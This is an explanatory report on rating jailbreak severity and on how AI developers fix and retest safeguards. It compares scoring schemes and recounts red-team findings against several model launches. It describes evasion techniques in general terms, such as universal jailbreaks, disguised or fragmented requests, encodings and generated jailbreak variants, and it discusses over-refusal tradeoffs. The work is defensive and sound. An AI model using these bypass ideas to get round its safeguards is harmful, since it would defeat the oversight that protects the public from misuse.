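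FAR.AI found a wide gap between the strongest and weakest models' safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it concludes that the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest models an attacker can reach. A company with strong safeguards could infer that a new jailbreak of its own model hardly matters, because attackers can use a weaker model instead. But if graders accept this reasoning, one company's poor safeguards will lower the priority of fixes at every other company.

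It would help to distinguish tools that are permanently available from those that may not be. No one can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so such a model can reasonably lower the score. A competitor's jailbroken model should count for much less, because the competitor may fix it next week. Anthropic's draft refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources," so a grader could count either. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common practice.

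### What a total can hide

Two very different jailbreaks can have the same total score. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has a total of 4, as does one that scores 1 on all four. The first could give an expert attacker a single devastating exploit, while the second gives many people a little help with a few minor tasks. A defender would be right to worry more about the first, but couldn't tell that from the totals alone.

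Anthropic's rule about raising levels can correct this if the grader uses it. The Forum built a correction into the calculation. Its graders score four components from 0 to 3, all very close to Anthropic's axes: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. According to Ferreira, capability gain limits how far the other three can raise or lower the rating, so a jailbreak with little gain can't be rated high just because it is popular, and one with a very large gain can't get the lowest rating just because it is hard to find.

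The top scores also differ. The Forum gives a 3 for capability gain when the jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards, while Anthropic reserves its top score for expert-level output. The Forum gives a 3 for scope when a jailbreak works without redesign in two entirely unrelated categories of attack.

Ferreira calls the two documents strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic helped found the Forum, but couldn't confirm that the company had a part in the new framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21, 2026. It advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

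Both schemes also rate a jailbreak lower if it is hard to find, which can penalize careful testers. The same jailbreak gets a lower discoverability score if a government institute finds it using inside information and keeps it confidential than if a stranger posts it online. This is correct as a measure of immediate danger, but an outsider may still find the technique, so the staff should treat a low score as an estimate of how much time they have.

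The security vendor 0DIN uses weights instead of a simple total. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives its formula as

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

where *V* and *M* are the shares of tested vendors and models that the jailbreak works on, *R* is the share of subject areas it can be adapted to, and *F* is how fully the answers provide the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% fidelity. It scores 6.95 out of 10. If the same jailbreak affected only one vendor and two models, the score would drop to 5.2, although the answers would be just as dangerous.

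Success on other companies' models therefore raises a jailbreak's score with 0DIN but could lower its capability gain on Anthropic's scale. Both approaches can be reasonable. 0DIN measures how widespread the weakness is, which would probably matter more to someone coordinating fixes across the industry. Anthropic measures how much one more weak model adds to what attackers can already do, which would matter more to a single developer deciding what to fix today.

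### How long the jailbreak holds up

A jailbreak may work for one answer but fail when the model has to carry out a long task. None of Anthropic's axes measures this directly. The CNAS scheme, which Hayum proposed for the US government a few days before Anthropic's draft appeared, has a separate axis for it, called depth. The grades rise from a jailbreak that works in a single exchange, to one that lasts through a conversation, to one that lasts while the model works as an agent, taking many steps by itself. Hayum writes that UK AISI had a single-exchange jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agentic work within days.

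His other three axes resemble Anthropic's. Universality measures whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one domain or across several domains. Unlocks measures how dangerous the resulting content is, given what is available elsewhere. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, from one sophisticated team up to anyone who can copy a published prompt. Hayum doesn't combine the four axes into a score, so a grader would have to decide whether high depth makes up for low diffusion. This avoids false precision, but two graders could agree on every axis and still disagree about which jailbreak is worse.

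OpenAI relied more on performance when it triaged jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It first checked whether a jailbreak succeeded on several graded examples, then tried it on longer benchmarks in which the model worked as an agent. The second step can show whether a jailbreak leaves the model competent enough to finish a difficult task, as the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search did.

The schemes can give the same jailbreak different ratings. For example, a tester might spend four weeks developing a jailbreak that gets a model to write working exploits for one type of database flaw. The model writes them faster than an expert could with existing tools, and almost always succeeds on the first try. But the jailbreak stops working when the model attempts a longer task, and the tester has told only the developer about it.

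On Anthropic's scale, the jailbreak would score high for capability gain and ease of weaponization, low for breadth and 0 for discoverability. Its overall rating might be in the middle, or higher if graders raised the level because the databases were important. On Hayum's axes, it would have dangerous unlocks but minimal depth and diffusion. In OpenAI's triage, it might pass the first check and then do badly on the long benchmarks, which would put it near the bottom of the list even though an attacker who needs only one exploit would have little reason to care about those benchmarks.

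The ranking could also reverse. A jailbreak that lasts for hours but helps only with tasks that free tools can already do could score very high on OpenAI's benchmarks and still be rated CJS-0. OpenAI compared the jailbroken model with the same model without its blocks, while Anthropic compares it with everything else an attacker could use. A careful triage team would make both comparisons.

### The systems the model can reach

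Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticizes Anthropic's four criteria for leaving out what the jailbroken model can reach and do. The same technique is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live servers than in a customer service chatbot. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly wants companies to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorized access to data, and not by the technique alone.

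This criticism applies best to attackers who reach a model through someone else's product. A criminal who jailbreaks Fable 5 from a private account can connect it to any tools they like, so the developer should assume a capable setup when it rates the finding. But a company that runs a chatbot on the model knows which of its databases the model can read, and its own rating should reflect that. Resilient Cyber expects most companies to skip this extra work, because most never did it for CVSS scores.

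### From cyber to biology

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both wrote their severity scales for cyber jailbreaks. Rating severity by what an attacker gains and how easily also works for biology, but several of the measurements are harder to apply there.

Graders can check whether an exploit written by a jailbroken model works by running it on an isolated computer. Growing a dangerous pathogen to check a model's instructions would be irresponsible, so graders would have to rely on expert judgment or harmless substitutes. A capability gain score would therefore usually be less certain in biology than in cybersecurity.

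Breadth also matters differently for biological weapons than for cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, a technique that works on ten kinds of flaw gives the attacker ten separate chances to do damage. Making a biological weapon is closer to one long process. A jailbreak that helps with nine of ten necessary steps may be useless to a novice who can't do the tenth, while a narrow jailbreak might be enough for an expert who needs help with only that step. Anthropic notes in its draft that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a harmful process, but a simple count of tasks wouldn't show which step an attacker needs help with.

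Anthropic's biology bounty focuses on universal jailbreaks. This sensibly directs testers' time toward the worst findings, but it doesn't help triage staff rank jailbreaks that aren't universal.

The distinction between experts and novices may also need adjusting for biology. Anthropic's top score for capability gain goes to output that would help an expert, because novices with ordinary hacking tools are already common. In biology, much of the worry is that a model could give many unskilled people an ability that few people have now. A scale that treats help for novices as minor could underrate a jailbreak that does this. Ease of weaponization wouldn't correct the error, because it measures skill with language models, not laboratory skill.

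0DIN's score covers chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs and copyright violations. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, explains that each category gets a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content the model produces. This method is easy to apply consistently, but it is a weak measure of how much a bypass increases an attacker's capability. A full answer copied from an old textbook could score high while giving an attacker nothing they could not find in a library.

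### Who assigns the score

The rating on any of these scales depends on who assigns it. A developer that gives a low rating to a jailbreak of its own model avoids embarrassment and can put off an expensive fix. Anthropic has published its criteria for cyber jailbreaks, which partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about hidden rubrics. According to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, the scale rates techniques that researchers report through Anthropic's HackerOne program. A researcher who submits a technique can now roughly predict its rating.

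The rule against lowering a level also restrains the developer, but only after the developer has assigned the four scores. A grader who wants a low rating can still get one by deciding that existing tools could do the same thing, because that makes capability gain 0 and ends the scoring.

However, outsiders can check this decision fairly easily. If a developer says that a free scanner or an older model can match the jailbreak, it can name the tool and the task so that someone else can try it. An appeal could work similarly, with the developer giving the reporter the score on each axis, the date and the tools it used for comparison. If the reporter disagreed, an outside grader would repeat the comparison. The grader would need access to the jailbreak and probably to a version of the model, under strict confidentiality. Reporters benefit from high ratings, since a critical finding helps their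 reputation, so the grader should be independent of them too.

Hayum proposes that the government, through CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), run a permanent process to take in new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and assess their severity. Companies would then no longer control their own ratings. But a government isn't neutral in a dispute with a company it is considering restricting, so it too should publish its criteria and give reasons for its ratings.

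Who maintains the scale also matters. Resilient Cyber argues that a framework run by the companies it is used to judge will lack credibility, and would prefer an industry-wide body such as the Cloud Security Alliance or OWASP, which publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP has its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber's post was written. The post's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Other founding members work at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

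There is currently more than one candidate for a standard severity scale. Anthropic linked to its own draft from a system card in September 2026, and the Forum's framework came out two months later. Two companies may therefore rate the same jailbreak differently, for example as a 3 and a 2, even if they agree on the facts.

### What should follow from a rating

A severity rating is most useful if people have agreed in advance how they will respond to it. Anthropic presents CJS mainly as a common language for developers and governments. It has separately promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and it could agree with them on which CJS level counts as "significant" before the next disagreement.

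Hayum proposes that the government match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. The mildest measure on his list is to patch the individual jailbreak. Beyond that, the developer could correct the safeguards more generally, restrict access to people who have verified their identity, or withdraw the model from the public. The government could also help protect likely targets. For example, if a jailbreak made it easier to attack hospital networks, the government could work with hospitals to secure them while the developer worked on a fix.

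Ferreira writes that the Forum would leave jailbreaks rated zero to ordinary measures, such as enforcing the platform's policies, so a zero rating doesn't mean that a developer should ignore the finding.

Experience in computer security suggests that deadlines for fixes shouldn't be tied too closely to a score, because a severe flaw that no one can reach may be less urgent than a moderate one that criminals are already using. Resilient Cyber reports that the US government long used CVSS scores to set deadlines for fixing flaws in its own systems. A directive from its cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced that approach with a decision process whose factors include whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

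AI developers can find out whether anyone is using a bypass more easily than most software makers can, because attackers run the model on servers belonging to the developer or its partners. Once staff understand a reported jailbreak, they can search for it in whatever past conversations they have kept. If they find other people using it, they should handle it sooner, even if its calculated severity level is low. The rating doesn't change if they find no one, though the search may have missed variants that look different.

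## What developers change in response to a report

Once triage staff decide that a bypass needs fixing, they have to find out which part of the safeguard stack let it through. Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot explained a laboratory step it should have refused to explain. The answer may have reached the tester by a route that no classifier checks. A classifier may have flagged the answer, but a software error may have kept the system from acting on the flag. The classifier may have scored the answer as harmless. Or the developer's written policy may allow the answer, in which case the tester disagrees with the policy.

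The repair depends on what caused the bypass. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card, released in July 2025, describes a rapid remediation team that handles every reported jailbreak. The team may reproduce the attack, confirm that OpenAI's systems missed it, patch those systems, update the policy and the safety tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining. Narrow repairs tend to be quick and easy to check. Broader repairs take longer and can break more of what already works, but they can also stop attacks that nobody has reported yet.

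### Product settings and ordinary code

In 2025 UK AISI found ways to get harmful content into or out of OpenAI's products without triggering moderation. OpenAI had configured the products in a way that allowed this, and fixed it by changing the configuration. Engineers need little more than a description of the gap to make a repair like this. For example, if a product scans typed messages but not uploaded spreadsheets, they can send the spreadsheets through the same scanner. They don't have to retrain anything, though the scanner will wrongly block some harmless spreadsheets and slow down the rest.

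Developers can repair ordinary code quickly. CAISI found an exploit chain against ChatGPT Agent that combined two software flaws with a hijacking of the agent, and OpenAI says that it fixed the chain within one business day. CAISI's team had learned how the system worked partly through early access, and later attacked the released product, partly with help from ChatGPT Agent. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short statement from CAISI's parent agency, confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies for details.

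An exploit chain is a good target for a fast fix because removing any one link stops the attack. OpenAI doesn't say what it changed, but correcting one of the software flaws might have been enough, even if attackers could still hijack the agent. Engineers can also read the corrected code and see why the flaw is gone.

To correct a classifier that gave a harmful request too low a score, staff need labelled examples and a training run. They then have to check the retrained classifier against ordinary traffic, because retraining can change the score of any request, including requests unrelated to the report. A developer that runs separate classifiers for several models has to repeat much of this work for each classifier.

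### Rules and enforcement

Some of UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to fix how its systems enforced a policy. Such a fix changes what happens after a violation but leaves the policy itself the same. OpenAI gives no examples, but one might be counting violations in two products against the same account.

Changing the policy itself is a bigger step. Before ChatGPT Agent's launch, testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of the 16, OpenAI either made a moderation or product fix or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. When a developer decides that its policy allows the reported content, it can close the report or tighten the policy. If a monitor works from written instructions, staff can change the wording without retraining the monitor, but they still have to test the new version.

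Broadening one sentence in a safeguard's rules can block a whole field of legitimate work. OpenAI's high-risk biology category already includes help that could contribute to vaccines. The company acknowledges that experts don't fully agree on what to restrict in such research, and it has chosen to err on the side of blocking.

Acting against accounts has a similar problem. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI calls such action "a coarse tool" because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models may also serve thousands of customers through one account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so it can act against one person without cutting off the others.

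### Retraining a classifier from a few examples

If a classifier scored an attack too low, developers usually retrain it. OpenAI did this after some of UK AISI's reports, and used the institute's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitors and to measure their performance. But a single report contains too few examples to improve a classifier much.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example. They showed a language model a successful jailbreak and asked it to summarize the strategy, then write similar jailbreaks aimed at other harmful requests, a step they called proliferation. They then trained the classifier on the generated jailbreaks together with harmless requests. They hoped developers could watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each family, instead of looking for a defense that never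 fails.

To test the idea, they took six families of jailbreak and three language models, each guarded by a classifier that checked incoming requests. For each family, they let the defense learn from one version of the attack and held back a variant, which might disguise the text differently or add another instruction. They generated 1,000 imitations per family and compared five defenses.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one observed example per attack family, it cut the success rate of new attacks by an average of 99.6% for the kind it had seen and 93.6% for unseen variants. A defense built from text-matching patterns also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effectiveness against the variants.

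When the classifier was trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 generated imitations per family, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time.

These conditions were easier for the defender than a live service would be. The variants were fixed in advance, so no one studied the retrained classifier and then attacked it, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may design around it. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests, but the test requests came from the same collection of chatbot conversations as the harmless training examples. The experiment showed how much a developer can learn from one report, but it didn't measure how long a safe update takes.

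### Updates in about a day

Later projects updated their classifiers continuously. The classifier in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reached its best protection after a median of two training steps per new attack, though some attacks took as many as 38. Attacks in an unusual encoding or a less common language took longer, and protection against them often leveled off lower. The updates did little damage to the classifier's performance on familiar material, where it kept a median F1 score of 85%. F1 combines how much harmful material a classifier catches with how often its flags are right.

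*DARWIN* (2026) pairs a classifier with an automated attacker that keeps developing new jailbreaks, so developers can train the classifier without waiting for a report. The resulting classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks.

The most useful figures on how long updates take come from Sangfor, a Chinese company with a commercial safety classifier. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report that adapting the classifier to a new threat took 40 to 90 hours by hand. Sangfor's automated system takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's security team confirms the threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models expand these into about 4,000 training examples, check the labels and concentrate the training on cases that the current classifier gets wrong. In two months, the system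 handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over.

About half of the generated training examples are harmless. If Sangfor used only harmful requests to train its classifier to block help with gambling, the classifier might learn to block any mention of gambling. The training set therefore includes harmless requests on the same subject, such as requests for material that discourages gambling.

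Two of the paper's authors work at Sangfor, which has an interest in these results. Its classifier is small, and some of the threats, such as gambling, are much less severe than help with a pathogen. A developer would want more checks before releasing an update that dealt with pathogens. Still, the figures suggest that a company can retrain a small classifier almost as fast as OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent, though it is much harder to find out in a day what else the retraining changed.

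### The cost of a lower threshold

A developer who needs a quick fix can lower the score at which the classifier blocks a request instead of retraining it. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks those at 0.80 or above. If a tester reports a jailbreak that scores 0.72, the developer can block it by lowering the threshold to 0.70.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
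|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 180 of 200 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 0.70 | 190 of 200 | 5,000 | 4% |

In this invented example, the change stops ten more harmful requests a day but blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or 400 for each harmful request stopped. That may be worth it if the ten requests could help someone grow a pathogen, but probably isn't if they would produce clumsy phishing emails. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones on real public services, so even a small rise in the false positive rate, here from 0.1% to 0.5%, affects a lot of people.

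OpenAI made this choice openly with ChatGPT Agent. It set the threshold of its topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. In testing, the classifier caught 96.0%, and about a quarter of what it flagged wasn't about biology. Those mistakes have little effect on users, because flagged content only goes to a second, more careful monitor. The second monitor's mistakes affect users more directly. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked, and about 35% of what it flagged should have been allowed. OpenAI wrote that it had put safety first and would sometimes block safe uses.

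OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. To reduce the disruption to users, it let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic accepted similar disruption with the classifier it trained for Fable 5 in June 2026.

A lower threshold can still be a good temporary measure. The developer can lower it on the day a report arrives, retrain the classifier, and raise it again once the new version scores the attack above the original threshold. This works only if someone is responsible for restoring the threshold.

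### Retraining the model

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse the reported kind of attack. The training data consists of harmful requests the model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. OpenAI keeps the biology safety training of its models separate from the training of its classifiers, so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same requests.

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, but Astra is also a different model, so the comparison doesn't show how much a developer would gain by retraining an existing model on a few reported jailbreaks.

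Retraining can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as OpenAI's biology tests show. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the share of safe responses to the most severe prompts rose from 90.0% to 96.1%, but the share of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse fell from 84.8% to 69.6%. GPT-5.5 raised the score on harmless requests to 91.7%, with little change on severe ones (95.8%). GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 98.9% on harmless requests but fell to 94.3% on severe ones. Better training can therefore reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness, but a change meant to improve one may still affect the other.

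Updating safety training is also a slow way to respond to a single report. Ming and colleagues call safety training expensive to update because it is built into the model's weights, the numbers that also determine how well the model writes code or explains a diagnosis. After changing them, a developer has to repeat tests unrelated to jailbreaks. The improvements OpenAI reports came with new models, and GPT-5.6 and Astra came about two months apart.

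### Redesigning the stack

Sometimes more training can't help because the classifier never receives the information it needs, and the developer has to change what it reads. For example, a classifier that judges each message separately may find nothing wrong with any part of a harmful request spread over ten messages.

Anthropic's September 2025 account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI describes a redesign of this broader kind. Government testers had built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, "rather than simply patching this individual exploit." Although the account was meant to show how much the collaboration had achieved, its other findings led to smaller changes. Anthropic patched a weakness that let hidden instructions mislead its early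 classifiers, improved its detection of encoded requests and adjusted filters that had missed harmful text in fragments.

Anthropic doesn't describe the new architecture or say how long it took to build, but the classifier design that Cunningham and colleagues published four months later gives an idea of the computing involved. An earlier version, which judged whole exchanges, added 150% to the computing the system needed. The final version first runs a check that needs little computing and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which reduced the extra computing to 3.5%. Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the final version at a little over half the rate of the earlier one. The final version refused 0.050% of production traffic, compared with 0.038% for the earlier one.

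Both rates are low compared with Anthropic's first system of this type. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The measurements aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a better design can stop more attacks while also blocking fewer harmless requests, which moving a threshold can't do.

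For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added a safeguard layer of classifiers that read the model's activations. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. A broad redesign can therefore add work to every later launch.

### While the fix is under way

Until a fix reaches the live product, anyone who knows the bypass can use it. This exposure usually begins before the developer hears of the problem. OpenAI took one business day to fix the flaws CAISI reported, but CAISI was attacking a released product, so others could have found the same flaws earlier. If testers find a bypass and the developer fixes it before launch, the public is never exposed to it.

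*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines how long a developer can safely take to respond. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns an imaginary developer that retrains its model and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. If the developer's tests show that risk is still heading above an acceptable level, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, and they built a simulation to see whether it would be short enough.

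In their model, safeguards reduce risk by costing attackers time. Suppose an attacker can make *Q* useful requests a day, and getting past the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) extra days. Then

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

where *p*_pre and *p*_post are the attacker's chances of success after a given time without and with safeguards. For example, an attacker who needs 60 answers and can use three a day would take 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 100 days, the same work takes 120. A universal jailbreak removes the delay. If one appeared when the attacker was halfway through, the remaining work would take 10 days instead of 60.

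In the simulation, the safeguards fail completely at a chosen moment, while many attackers are at different stages. With Clymer and colleagues' example numbers, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, so a developer that responded within a month would be in time. But that level applies to the expected harm from all attackers combined, and the attacker in the example above would finish well within the month.

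A daily update would do much more to stop that person, who would get about three useful answers before the jailbreak stopped working. This assumes that the update also blocks close variants and that attackers gain little by asking for everything at once and saving the answers. The second assumption seems doubtful if attackers expect a patch the next day.

The three months also depend on who is attacking. Clymer and colleagues model novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt, and they leave faster threats as an open problem. Peng and colleagues also doubt that rapid response is enough when a single answer could cause serious harm. Cyberattacks may often fall between these cases. OpenAI is reassured that a serious operation needs dozens to hundreds of turns, but an AI agent can get through hundreds of turns much faster than a novice can complete a laboratory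 procedure. If a jailbreak lets an agent write working exploits, the developer may have to restrict access before retraining the classifier.

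## Whether fixes are attacked again

Developers often write that they have "mitigated" a finding, which means that they changed something and usually that the old attack then failed. To learn more, someone has to attack the changed safeguards. How much they learn depends on how freely they can search for attacks and which version they test.

### From replay to fresh attack

A replay test is the easiest check, because anyone who has the original report can run it with little skill. A developer can also keep every old attack and replay them all whenever it changes the safeguards, to check that the change hasn't undone an earlier fix. Software engineers call this regression testing.

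Replaying the reported attack doesn't show whether a fix is good or shallow. The attack would fail even if the developer had only blocked the exact wording in the report. Peng and colleagues' text-matching defense, for example, did well against familiar attacks but much worse against variants. The attack would also fail if the developer had blocked every question on the subject, so testers should run harmless requests alongside the replay.

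Testers can learn more by varying the attack. They might reword it, or try it on prohibited questions that weren't in the report. If the variants fail too, the fix covers at least some similar attacks. But whoever writes the variants decides how much they differ from the original. If a developer trains a classifier on machine-generated imitations of the attack and then tests it on more imitations from the same source, the test mostly shows that the classifier learned to catch that kind of imitation.

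In a fresh attack test, the testers may use any method. The team that made the original report is well suited to this because it already knows how the safeguards behave. If it succeeds, the safeguards are still breakable. If it fails, the developer learns only that this team found no bypass in the time it had, so six weeks of failed attempts are much stronger evidence than an afternoon of them.

A fresh attack also shows how much effort a bypass takes. Replaying an existing attack shows only whether it still works, so it would not have revealed the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described.

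If a different team with different habits also fails to bypass the fix, that is further evidence that the fix stops more than one team's style of attack. But new testers may fail because they don't yet know the system, so their failure is weak evidence until they have had time to learn it.

These results apply only to the version that the testers attacked, and the safeguards may change again within days. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 records that, within two days of release, the company had changed the behavior of the safeguard that limits help with building frontier AI models. New attacks on an earlier version can miss a weakness that a later update introduced, and replaying old attacks on the launch configuration covers only known attacks. The best evidence would come from an outside team with plenty of time to try new attacks on the launch configuration.

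### The record, launch by launch

Developers' claims about recent launches rest on quite different kinds of test.

| Launch | Claim or result | Kind of test | Version attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | UK AISI tested again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards | Fresh attack by the same team | Successive prototypes |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | OpenAI updated its safeguards after UK AISI's universal jailbreak | UK AISI couldn't verify the result | Misconfigured test version |
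| GPT-5.5 | The safeguards blocked other outside testers' verified high-severity jailbreaks | Replay | Launch configuration |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours | Fresh attack | Final launch version |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round | Fresh attack by the same team | Successive versions |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI mitigated all findings from four private teams | Replay | Version after the fixes |
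| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's best automated attack fell from 10.0% to 0% | Replay by the developer | Version after the fixes |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Old jailbreaks and variations on them produced no working exploits | Replay and variants, by the developer | Model with its safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | New searches found more jailbreaks | Fresh attack by the developer | Model with its safeguards |
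| GPT-6 Astra | Four private teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | Fresh attack by outside teams | Testing interface |

### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5

OpenAI describes a repeating process in which UK AISI probed a prototype of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI probed again. This is a demanding retest because the testers could look for a new way in each time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that testers exposed seven universal exploits and that OpenAI's engineers deployed fixes for testers' findings before launch. Testers have the least time to attack fixes that are deployed in the last few days before a launch.

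The process worked less well for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that took six hours of expert work to develop. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports much the same account from UK AISI.

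UK AISI had found a way past OpenAI's safeguards on every request it tried. OpenAI then made several updates, but the version it gave UK AISI to check had a configuration issue, so the institute couldn't verify how well the final configuration worked or whether it blocked the bypass. OpenAI released the model anyway, though it deserves credit for disclosing this.

OpenAI makes a firmer claim about the jailbreaks its other outside testers found in their cyber campaigns. It reports that the safeguards in the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity ones. For biology, it reports that experts who kept trying could get past the model's own refusals, but that the safety reasoner detected the high-priority jailbreaks.

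These results are useful evidence because they come from replaying jailbreaks on the right configuration. But the claim covers only "verified" and "high-severity" jailbreaks, which leaves out any that OpenAI couldn't reproduce or rated as less serious. It also doesn't include the number of jailbreaks the safeguards blocked.

### Claude Fable 5 before launch

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that UK AISI attacked the final launch version of Fable 5. It took a few hours to achieve the single-question jailbreak that Hayum mentioned and about two days to extend it to agentic work, but it didn't get the model to complete a long malicious task.

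The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from these times. It called them "interim results from a compressed testing window," and it had to adapt its methods considerably for long agentic tasks. The times therefore don't show whether Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than another model.

Anthropic concluded from all its testing that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)." That seems fair for long attacks, which UK AISI couldn't complete in the time it had, but it is harder to accept for single questions, since a few hours is not much time even for experts. SC Media also mentions testing that found no universal jailbreaks, but that testing was on an earlier version of the safeguards, so the result is weaker evidence about the version the public received.

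UK AISI tested how well the finished safeguards held up against a new attack, but the test couldn't show whether Anthropic could fix what the testers found. That question became urgent a few days later, when Anthropic had to train a new classifier, which CAISI then tested.

### GPT-5.6

UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI improved the safeguards between rounds of testing. OpenAI writes that the institute often developed them within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently without reducing its performance on public hacking benchmarks.

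OpenAI generally retests a jailbreak after mitigating it, so its statement that it mitigated UK AISI's specific jailbreaks is probably based on replaying them. UK AISI's expectation that more testing would find similar jailbreaks is about new attacks. The two statements are consistent, but UK AISI's is more useful for judging how the safeguards would fare against a new attacker.

UK AISI succeeded in every round, though the fixes may still have made its work harder. The results would be more encouraging if each round had taken longer than the last, but OpenAI doesn't give times for individual rounds.

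OpenAI also reports that it mitigated everything that four private teams found before launch. It improved the safeguards while these teams were still testing, so they probably attacked some of the fixes as well. But the claim covers only attacks they had already reported. A developer that fixed every reported attack could make the same claim whether there were two or fifty, and it wouldn't show how many jailbreaks the testers missed.

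The most precise figures come from OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model at first solved 10.0% of the tasks, and it solved none after OpenAI added more mitigations.

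OpenAI specifies that the success rate dropped from 10.0% to 0% "for this attack." The developer replayed one of its own attacks against safeguards that it had improved with that attack in mind. The result shows that the mitigations stopped this attack, which matters if it would otherwise have worked on the public model, but it doesn't show that the next attack would also fail. UK AISI's experts were finding universal jailbreaks within hours during the same period, so the best result of a very large automated search was a poor guide to what skilled people could do.

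### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its staff replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks didn't produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The staff then systematically varied the established attacks and again got no successful exploits. When they searched for new techniques, however, they found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits.

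None of the replays and variations succeeded, but OpenAI's own staff could still jailbreak the model with new attacks. OpenAI made mitigations for these new jailbreaks and says that it continues to test those mitigations against new and adapted attacks, so the retesting was still going on at launch.

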